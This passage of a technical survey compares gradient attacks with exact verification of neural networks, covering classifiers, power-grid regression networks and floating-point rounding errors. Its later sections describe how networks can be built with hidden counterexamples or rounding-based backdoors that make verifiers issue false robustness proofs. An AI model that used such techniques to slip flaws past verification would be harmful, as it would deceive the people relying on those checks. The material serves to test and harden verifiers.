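| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 |
| Networks that encode 3-SAT formulas | 34 | 50 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 |
| All others | 39 | 45 |

The sentence classifiers account for almost two thirds of PGD's total, and without them its share falls to 81%. But most of the remaining shortfall comes from two artificial benchmarks, the 3-SAT networks and SoundnessBench. On the five benchmarks of image and malware classifiers, PGD found 234 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 238.

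These figures could overstate PGD's success, because α,β-CROWN left 113 instances undecided on the same five benchmarks, and nobody knows whether they have counterexamples. If all of them did, PGD's share would be 67% instead of 98%. Many verifiers also run a gradient attack before the slower exact search, so finding almost as many counterexamples as a verifier doesn't show that PGD works as well as exact search on the hard cases.

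The choice of instances can bias the counts in the other direction. Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers of a power grid benchmark adjusted the perturbations and thresholds until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded. In 2026, PGD found no counterexamples on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN found six. Such a benchmark is useful for testing whether a tool can find counterexamples that PGD misses, but it cannot show how often PGD fails on ordinary problems.

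A benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers that are not piecewise-linear, used an even stricter filter. It excluded every image that PGD could attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, as well as images that were easy to verify. In 2026 no tool found a counterexample in the 200 remaining instances, and α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of them have none. So in at least 61% of these harder instances, PGD found no attack because none exists. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result should be treated with caution because Marabou also reported 100% on this benchmark in 2023, and its proofs turned out to be unsound.

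Gradients help to find counterexamples. On the sentence classifiers, PGD, which uses gradients, found 662 counterexamples, while SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, found 203.

### Counterexamples hidden from gradient attacks

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that PGD can perform very badly on networks designed to defeat it. Tjeng and colleagues had suggested that training could make a network look robust to PGD by placing many adversarial examples at distances close to ε. Zhou, Shen and colleagues built networks of this kind to test whether verifiers report false proofs.

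For half of their synthetic images, they chose a random perturbation and a wrong label in advance. Every coordinate of the perturbation had a size between rε and ε, for a constant r below 1, which kept the planted input away from the original. They then trained the network with two objectives:

- The network should give each planted input its wrong label, but only by a small margin. A large margin made the planted input easier for gradient attacks to find.
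- The network should resist PGD everywhere else. New perturbations in each round of training undid earlier progress, so they kept a sliding window of recent ones and trained on all of them.

After training, the benchmark excluded any instance in which a stronger attack could find a counterexample, leaving 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which had reported proofs for instances with known counterexamples.

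In the 2026 competition's version, PGD found none of the counterexamples, α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. Zhou and colleagues selected the instances because gradient attacks fail on them, so PGD's score of zero doesn't reflect its normal performance. It does show that when a network comes from someone with a reason to hide its flaws, resistance to PGD is weak evidence that the network is robust.

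### When the attack does better

An exact method that runs out of time can find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. Tjeng and colleagues repeated their test at ε = 0.1 with the free solver GLPK, which proved an adversarial error of at least 3.50%, compared with PGD's 4.11%. With Gurobi, the same formulation gave the exact error, 4.38%. Another free solver, Cbc, reached 4.30%.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that model control systems. The exact tool nnenum usually found counterexamples faster than PGD, but on hard instances it failed while PGD succeeded in a reasonable time.

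Using a gradient attack and a verifier together is usually better than using only one. In *Veriphi* (2026), a quick attack on 512 MNIST images at ε = 0.1 found adversarial examples for 40% of them, so the verifier only had to check the other 60%. The average time fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds per image. The verifier was α-CROWN without splitting, so the test shows how much time an attack can save but not how many vulnerable images the attack missed.

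### The gap between attacks and relaxations

When exact search is too slow, researchers often run an attack and a relaxation to get a lower and an upper limit on the adversarial error. A wide gap between the two could come from an attack that misses adversarial examples, a relaxation that is too loose, or both. Tjeng and colleagues' exact results divide the gap for the four convolutional digit classifiers. The figures are percentage points of adversarial error:

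| ε | Gap between PGD and relaxation | Due to PGD | Due to relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 7.96 | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| 0.3 | 12.33 | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| 0.4 | 23.27 | 9.76 | 13.51 |

The relaxation causes most of the gap in every row, even though training optimised these networks for that relaxation. But PGD's share of the gap rises from 16% at ε = 0.1 to 42% at ε = 0.4, so treating PGD's result as exact would wrongly attribute the whole gap to the relaxation.

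Relaxations do worse on networks that were not trained for them. On small digit classifiers with ordinary training, the best proven lower bound on the L∞ minimum distortion was less than half the exact value. A network robust to changes of 0.1 would appear robust only to changes of about 0.05.

In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues tested whether more computation could close the gap to PGD. Fast methods usually solve the triangle relaxation only approximately, so the team used more than 22 CPU-years to solve it exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with both ordinary and robust training. This did not narrow the gap by much. The team called this limit on methods that relax each unit separately a "convex relaxation barrier". Branch and bound can overcome this limit, as can joint relaxations of several units.

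### From small classifiers to large models

None of these miss rates can be applied directly to a large model. The rate depends on ε, how the network was trained and how long the attack ran, and it varied from 11% to 43% even for one architecture. Most of the exact results also come from networks that are tiny or trained to be robust, because those are the ones exact search can handle.

For a large image classifier with ordinary training, PGD might miss fewer images than it did here. In Carlini and colleagues' small network with ordinary training, the nearest adversarial examples were at an average L∞ distance of 0.038. At ε = 0.1, an attack could find an adversarial example at twice that distance and still succeed. Robust training removes these nearby adversarial examples, which leaves more images with a minimum distortion close to ε. This is an extrapolation that no exact search has checked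 on a large classifier.

Large language models are larger than these classifiers, and they are also not piecewise-linear, because their attention layers multiply activations together and apply a softmax. The exact methods for ReLU networks therefore don't apply to them without changes. The models' inputs are also sequences of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot simply move each coordinate a small step along the gradient.

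Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on a large problem will probably also fail on a small one, where exact search can expose the failure. A failed test on a small network is therefore a reason to doubt the defence at any size. A successful test gives some additional confidence, but they say it does not guarantee that the defence will work at a larger scale.

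## Case studies of regression networks

The output of a regression network can be a steering command, a power level or a cost, so its largest possible value matters. Researchers have searched for such extremes mainly in controllers and electricity grids.

### Alternating gradient ascent with an exact query

Dutta and colleagues built a tool called Sherlock, which uses gradients to find high outputs quickly and a mixed-integer program to check whether it has missed a higher one. To find the maximum to within a tolerance δ, it works as follows:

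1. Start from any permitted input. Compute the gradient there and solve a linear program for the highest output in the current linear region. Repeat from the new point until the output stops rising, and call the result u.
2. Ask the mixed-integer solver for any permitted input whose output is at least u + δ.
3. If the solver finds one, go back to step 1 and start from it. If it proves that none exists, stop and report u + δ.

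For example, Sherlock can search for the maximum output of the one-input network from the first section on the interval from 0 to 6, with δ = 0.001. Starting from x = 3, the linear program moves to x = 6, where the output is 4. The solver then searches for an output of at least 4.001 and might return x = 0.9, where the output is 4.5. A linear program moves from there to the peak of 5 at x = 1. The solver proves that no output reaches 5.001, so Sherlock reports 5.001. Each successful query raises the best output by at least δ, so the cycle must end. The search for the minimum works the same way with the signs reversed.

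Dutta and colleagues applied Sherlock to a network that steers a simulated system with three state variables. It had hidden layers of 300 and 200 units, and they had trained it to imitate a conventional controller. When each state variable lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the command lies between −2.68772 and 3.00263. With the tolerance of 0.001, this range is exact for practical purposes. They give no running time for it, but they do for six networks that they trained to imitate known functions of two inputs:

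| Hidden units | Sherlock | Reluplex with repeated queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 500 | 17.8 s | Over 1 hour |
| 500 | 7.6 s | Over 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | Over 1 hour |
| 1,500, in six layers | 9 min 48 s | Over 1 hour |

Reluplex was slower even though it only had to narrow the range to within 0.01. However, Dutta and colleagues didn't time mixed-integer optimisation without the gradient steps, so the test doesn't show how much those steps helped.

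Sherlock did much worse on random networks with ten inputs and five hidden layers of 50 units. With a 20-minute limit, it solved 99 out of 100 when 5% of the weights were non-zero, 8 when 20% were, and none when half were.

### Worst cases in electricity grids

Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow. They decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost and no generator or power line exceeds its limit. A neural network can predict the answer about 100 times faster than a conventional solver, but its prediction may break a limit.

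Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, searched for the largest violation that such networks can cause. They trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, for each of seven test grids. The grids had 9 to 300 buses, which are the points where generators, loads and lines connect. The inputs were the loads, each of which could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They used a common linear approximation of the physics, so the flow on each line is a linear function of the loads and the network's outputs. A mixed-integer program can therefore maximise the violation directly.

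The table compares the result with the largest violation on any of the 100,000 training and test samples. All violations are in megawatts and averaged over the five networks.

| Buses | Loads | Generator limits, samples | Generator limits, search | Line limits, samples | Line limits, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
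| 57 | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 300-bus grid, the search found a generator violation of 3,658.5 MW, about 16% of the grid's maximum load and 7.7 times the largest violation in the samples. The average violation over the test samples was 15 MW. On the 57-bus grid, the search found that no permitted combination of loads overloads a line. Tightening the bounds took an average of 3.4 minutes on a laptop, and solving the two mixed-integer programs took another 1.4 minutes.

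For generator limits, the gap between the results of random sampling and search grows with the number of loads. One likely reason is that random samples rarely come near the corners of a high-dimensional box. Suppose an output were the sum of 199 loads, each varying independently over the same range. Its maximum would be at a corner, but the best of 100,000 random samples would typically get less than a fifth of the way from the output's value at the centre to that maximum. With three loads, the best sample would get about 97% of the way.

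The worst inputs were on the boundary of the domain. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed each load's range to 68–92% on three of the grids, every worst case fell below 20% of its original value. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider range of loads than it will face in use.

The physics also contributes, because one generator, called the slack generator, makes up any difference between demand and the total output of the others. The others' prediction errors therefore add up at the slack generator, which had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks.

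Each of these searches covers the grid's whole operating domain, which includes every input the operator expects, whereas a local attack covers only small changes around one set of loads. However, the larger box usually leaves more units unstable.

Venzke and colleagues fixed an average of 57% of the ReLUs as always on or always off because those units never changed state on the samples. They did not prove that the units stay in that state over the whole domain. An input that changes one of them could cause a larger violation, so the results, which they call exact, are proven maxima only if no such input exists.

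Megawatts of overload are easier to interpret than a change in a classifier's score, and they indicate how serious an error could be. But the networks were small, and Venzke and colleagues trained all 35 themselves on public test grids. The results show that testing on samples can miss very large violations, but not how common such violations are in networks that operators might use. The finding isn't confined to one study. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites three studies of networks that predict solutions to optimisation problems, and in all three the worst case was often orders of magnitude worse than the average.

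### A gradient attack and exact search on larger grids

Random sampling is a weaker baseline for exact search than a gradient attack, which can move straight towards a corner of the perturbation region. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides a harder test. It measures how much more a network's generation plan can cost than the cheapest plan for the same loads, including a penalty for overloaded lines.

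Because the cheapest plan changes with the loads, earlier work, including Venzke and colleagues', treated this as one optimisation problem inside another and added conditions to the mixed-integer program that force the comparison plan to be the cheapest. Chen and colleagues proved that these conditions are unnecessary. The solver can choose the loads and any workable comparison plan together, maximising the network's cost minus the comparison plan's cost. A cheaper comparison plan makes this difference larger, so the maximum always uses the cheapest one. In one test on a 300-bus grid, the simpler program reduced the average solution time from 1,303 to 421 seconds.

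They also ran a projected gradient attack from many starting points, using 200 parallel threads. In the table, all loads on the 300-bus grid can rise or fall together by the percentage shown, and each can also vary separately by up to 5%.

| Common change in load | Extra cost, attack | Extra cost, exact | Attack falls short by | Attack time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $544,924 | $546,038 | 0.20% | 5 s | 63 s |
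| ±1% | $562,348 | $564,263 | 0.34% | 7 s | 166 s |
| ±2% | $572,166 | $572,464 | 0.05% | 37 s | 421 s |
| ±5% | $572,166 | $651,164 | 12.1% | 49 s | 10,508 s |

The attack nearly found the maximum in the three smaller sets, but it found no higher output when the common change grew from 2% to 5%. It returned the same $572,166 at 10% and 20%. Both of these sets contain the 5% set, so their true maximums are at least $651,164, and the attack's result is at least 12% too low.

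The solver also failed on the larger sets. After six hours, the worst cases it had found were $596,983 at 10% and $582,808 at 20%, both below the value it had already proved possible at 5%.

Part of the attack's shortfall may come from its objective. Computing the cheapest plan at every step would take too long, so the attack used an estimate based on 50,000 solved examples. A gradient attack on the network's output alone would not need this estimate.

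On a grid with 1,354 buses, the attack found a larger extra cost than the exact solver, which never finished its search. With a common change of 20%, the attack found an extra cost of $571,253 in 76 seconds, while the solver found $359,722 in six hours. Starting the solver from the attack's result raised the figure to $578,732. The solver's proven upper limit was $236 million, about 400 times higher, and the true maximum could lie anywhere between the two.

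### Other comparisons on regression outputs

A test in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* is closer to a local attack. Three small networks estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway from a 16-by-8-pixel greyscale image. The task was to find the largest distance each network could output when every pixel could change slightly. Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer tool solved all 180 cases, in an average of 17.5 seconds each.

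The same study ran three gradient methods on these cases and on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. PGD took a median of 0.19 seconds. L-BFGS, which also estimates how the slope changes, came closest to the true maxima. Most results were close to the maxima, but some were well below them. The study shows the gaps only in a plot that combines both kinds of network, so it gives no average gap for the runway networks.

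*Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared heuristics on much larger networks, with up to 1,000 inputs and eight hidden layers of 10,000 units. One heuristic, like Sherlock's local search, solves a linear program in the current region and steps into the next. The others follow the gradient, with or without random jumps when progress stalls. After two hours, the linear-program method was best on the smallest networks, while gradient steps with jumps did better on most of the larger ones. The networks had random weights. Their true maxima are unknown, so even the best method's results could be far below them.

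Few other studies seem to compare PGD with exact search on a regression output, so most of the evidence about how often gradient attacks fail to find the worst case comes from classifiers.

### Cases with only a bound

When exact search is too slow, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, replace the original network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals. The smaller network's output range is guaranteed to contain the original's. It is faster to search, but the resulting range is less precise.

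Exact methods for ReLU networks don't apply directly when the quantity of interest isn't piecewise-linear. In the full equations for alternating current (AC), for example, power is the product of voltage and current. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to handle this. In the first, a network predicts generator settings and a separate iterative solver calculates the voltages, but bounds can't be propagated through the solver. In the second, a network predicts every voltage directly, so currents and power flows follow from simple formulas that bounds can be propagated through. Adding the worst-case bounds to the training objective substantially reduced the worst-case violations. The paper reports certified outer bounds, not exact maxima, for grids with 57 to 793 buses.

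Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied networks that choose which power lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. They asked how much demand could go unserved after operators adjusted the generators to limit the shortfall. They relaxed the operators' optimisation problem, which can only make the shortfall smaller, and used a local search to find inputs that maximise this relaxed shortfall. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the worst case. The bound was always higher than the largest shortfall found by random sampling. The networks had up to about 10 million parameters and used smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLUs.

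*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* studies a network that reconstructs an image from a noisy radio signal. Bound propagation gave a certified upper limit of 0.128 on the reconstruction error. In transmissions between two radios, using images from ten classes, the worst observed error was 0.082, which is within that limit. The test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from signals that would cause larger errors but didn't occur in the test.

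These bounds depended heavily on how the researchers described the perturbation set. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates every symbol in the signal by the same angle. Giving each symbol its own interval allows the symbols to rotate by different angles, which such an error cannot cause. When the researchers described the shared rotation with two numbers, the median bound for their largest network fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

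When a network controls a system, each command changes the system's state and therefore the network's next input. Sherlock bounds a single command, but not the states that a long series of commands could lead to. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this problem, in which four tools analysed 12 benchmarks. Such tools generally compute an outer bound on the states the system can reach. The bound after one step becomes the set of possible inputs for the next, so a small overestimate can grow with every step.

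## Floating-point tests of exact answers

Exact search proves its answers for a network that calculates with real numbers. In practice, networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds almost every result. The largest output of the running network can therefore differ from the proven maximum. Most verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic, so their proofs can contain rounding errors too.

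### How rounding can switch a unit

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It can store 16,777,216 (2^24) but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Suppose a unit's argument is

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

Adding from left to right gives 0, so the unit is off, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1, so the unit is on. The same thing happens at 2^53 in the 64-bit format, which keeps 53 binary digits.

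Users often can't control the order of additions. According to *TAO* (2025), results vary because deployed systems add numbers in different orders, merge operations and schedule work differently. Removing this variation slows computation and takes engineering effort.

Rounding errors are usually much smaller than in this example. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth and found that the outputs changed irregularly, even though no ReLU switched. The network as computed in floating point is therefore not exactly piecewise-linear.

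Mixed-integer solvers add another source of error because they accept small violations of constraints. Suppose a solver treats the on/off variable a as a whole number whenever it is within 0.00001 of 0 or 1. If a unit's upper limit u is 1,000, the constraint h ≤ u·a lets an "off" unit output 0.01. On its own, this tolerance can only raise the computed maximum, and running the network at the solver's input shows the discrepancy. Rounding inside the solver is more dangerous because it may cause the solver to discard a case that contains the true maximum.

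### Proofs that turned out to be wrong

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer tool, on a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier. For each classifier, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found the permitted input with the smallest margin and changed its pixels by random amounts of up to 0.0000002.

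They repeated this for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that changed the network's prediction, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such input. This happened in 32 of 64 cases with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in 8 of 64 with the best of the others.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network built to exploit rounding. It contains a unit that adds 10^17, −10^17 and 1, like the example above. When the network runs, the large numbers cancel first and the unit switches on. In the solver's calculations, rounding removes the 1, so the unit seems to be always off.

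They used this unit to add a backdoor to one of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise predict. Every test image therefore has an adversarial example at ε = 0.1, but MIPVerify reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as without the backdoor. Other tools also gave false proofs for this network. Neurify wrongly certified as safe all 1,000 images it processed, nnenum 180 of 980, and RefinePoly 33 of 980.

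*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) tests verifiers on unmodified images. For each image, it first finds an adversarial example and computes its L₂ distance from the image, then uses a verifier to check whether the network is robust up to that distance. The verifier should never certify that it is. For an ordinary digit classifier with 100 hidden units, a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16%. β-CROWN, the bounding method in α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a tiny classifier with positive weights.

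Some of these errors may come from the distance calculation, which also involves rounding. In Jin and colleagues' tests on linear digit classifiers, the highest failure rate fell from 23% to 0.16% when they replaced the computed distance with a guaranteed upper limit. They did not repeat the neural-network tests this way.

In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built backdoors that depend on the computer instead of the input. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) says the trigger can be the order of additions or the numerical precision. A verifier's result can therefore be correct for the full-precision network but wrong for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues report that their attack misleads every sound verifier they know of.

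### Ordinary networks

Murray tested whether these failures occur only with networks or inputs built to cause them. The verifier used in the test does all its own calculations in exact fractions, so any false proof must come from rounding in the network. It multiplies ε by an upper limit on how fast the margin can change, and certifies an image if the result is too small to change the prediction.

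Murray ran PGD on each certified image for three ordinary image classifiers at standard values of ε and found no false certificates. He then added a bias of at least a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect at the output. This changes almost nothing with real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it made the rounding errors about a million times larger, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. PGD then found false certificates for all three classifiers.

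| Test | Network | Images and radius | False proofs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard | Trained for robustness | Dimmed images, usual radius | 82 of 320 |
| Zombori and colleagues, MIPVerify | Contains a backdoor | Test images, usual radius | 95.6% |
| Jin and colleagues, mixed-integer | Ordinary | Test images, radius chosen to cause errors | 16% |
| Murray | Ordinary | Test images, usual radius | None |
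| Murray | Very large biases added | Test images, usual radius | 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% |

The reply is therefore mostly right about ordinary networks, test images and radii. But Murray's verifier is conservative, so it has some margin for rounding errors, unlike exact search. Jia and Rinard also cite two earlier studies in which Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks, although neither study was designed to fool a verifier.

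The reply fails when the network comes from someone who might want to cheat, because they can build the special kind of network that the 2025 backdoors and Murray's biases both need. Precision also matters for the ordinary classifiers, where Murray found false certificates only at radii of up to 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, but up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Rounding errors are more likely to affect a search for the maximum than a yes-or-no question, because the maximum is an upper bound with no margin for error. If the true maximum is 4.5, an output rounded up in its last digit exceeds it. Adding a small tolerance, such as the 0.001 that Dutta and colleagues use, should be more than enough for an ordinary small network in 64-bit arithmetic. No fixed tolerance is safe for every network, because an attacker can make the errors arbitrarily large by choosing large weights and biases.

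### Checking a maximum and checking a bound

A search for the maximum should return an input that attains it and a proof that no other input gives a larger output. The input is easy to check by running the network on it. For the two-input example network, we run the network at (−1, −1) and check that the output is 4.5. If we use the same software and hardware as the deployed network, the check also accounts for rounding.

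Running the network on more inputs can refute the second part of the answer, the bound, but can never confirm it. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers of the verification competition rerun the network on every counterexample and ignore the output that the tool reported. But a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

A gradient attack can catch some of an exact verifier's mistakes. On the backdoored digit classifier, PGD found adversarial examples for more than 30% of images, compared with 4.38% for MIPVerify. But when Zombori and colleagues changed the trigger to a nine-pixel pattern, PGD's success rate fell below 3%.

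There may be no short proof of the second part in general. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that if every true claim of this kind had a proof of polynomial length, then NP would equal coNP, so any problem whose "yes" answers have short proofs would also have short proofs for its "no" answers. Whether NP equals coNP is a major open question.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

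Long proofs can still be useful if a simple program can check them. A modern verifier is so complicated that proving its code correct would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). A checker is much smaller, and if it accepts the proof, we don't need to trust the verifier.

Marabou can produce such proofs for several piecewise-linear activations. The proof is a tree of on/off splits, and each branch ends with weights that combine the constraints into a false statement. In the example network, the statement −0.5 ≥ 0 rules out having units 1 and 2 both on. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the result is false. If Marabou wrongly discarded a branch because of rounding, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The check can also fail when the answer is right but the proof contains an error.

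The checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou, and recommends writing checkers in languages that make it easier to prove them correct. Researchers have since built a checker and proved it correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format that any solver could use, in which the weights are exact fractions.

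Proofs can become very large because every remaining branch needs its own weights, and not every verifier can produce them. Most importantly, a proof about the real-number network does not cover rounding when the network runs, so it would not stop the 2025 backdoors.

### Allowing for rounding in the network

One remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the interval between them always contains the true value. When Jin and colleagues computed the safe radius this way for random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell from about 50% to zero. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but according to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume real numbers.

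Outward rounding can also cover errors in the network itself, but the extra width accumulates. Murray measured the cost for GPUPoly, a tool that propagates bounds on a GPU, and for his own method, which computes a separate limit on the network's rounding error. The table shows the percentage of test images that each tool certified and the network classified correctly, with and without an allowance for 32-bit rounding:

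| Classifier | GPUPoly, without | GPUPoly, with | Murray's method, without | Murray's method, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Clothing | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |

(The tools used different perturbation sets, so each is comparable only with itself. GPUPoly's figures come from a modified version that underestimates the rounding; the released version did worse.)

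In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates by allowing for rounding. However, both tools rely on relaxation, and exact search that also allows for rounding is much less developed. Murray reports that FMIPVerify, a mixed-integer tool of this kind, has results only for small networks on images of 7 by 7 pixels.

Computing with exact fractions would remove rounding from the verifier. Jia and Rinard point out that this would probably make mixed-integer solvers too slow, and that each unit's limits would also have to be calculated exactly. The result would still apply only to a network that runs without rounding, and they say they know of no deep-learning library that can run one that way.

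Another option is to analyse the network's program code, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on this task. According to Murray, the largest network in the paper has 170,000 parameters and the verifiers solved few of the problems.

Changing the network may be easier. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest permitted value removes the error completely, so the verifier's calculations match the network's. The drawbacks are that the network is coarser and that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

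Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against their own backdoor, which is to randomly change each weight by up to one part in a billion. The two large numbers then no longer cancel exactly, so the 1 no longer determines whether the unit is on. This disables the backdoor about half the time. In a network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 98.3% of test images. The noise did not change the classifier's accuracy, but the defence isn't designed for other attacks.

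### Finding software errors with hidden counterexamples

Software bugs, as well as rounding, can cause false proofs. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors that SoundnessBench exposed in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a bug in a shared software library, which treated layers that average neighbouring values as if their averaging windows never overlapped. The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's errors involved networks that aren't piecewise-linear, and the cause of those errors is still unknown.

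Of the 206 hidden counterexamples, 137 were in ordinary fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks, and no verifier gave a false proof for any of those 137. This is reassuring about software errors, although the verifiers often timed out.

The benchmark is less useful for detecting rounding errors. On two of its networks, the hidden counterexamples were on average 0.0003 and 0.0007 past the decision boundary. These distances are small enough that gradient attacks miss the counterexamples, but much larger than the usual effects of 32-bit rounding, so a verifier that ignores rounding could still pass.
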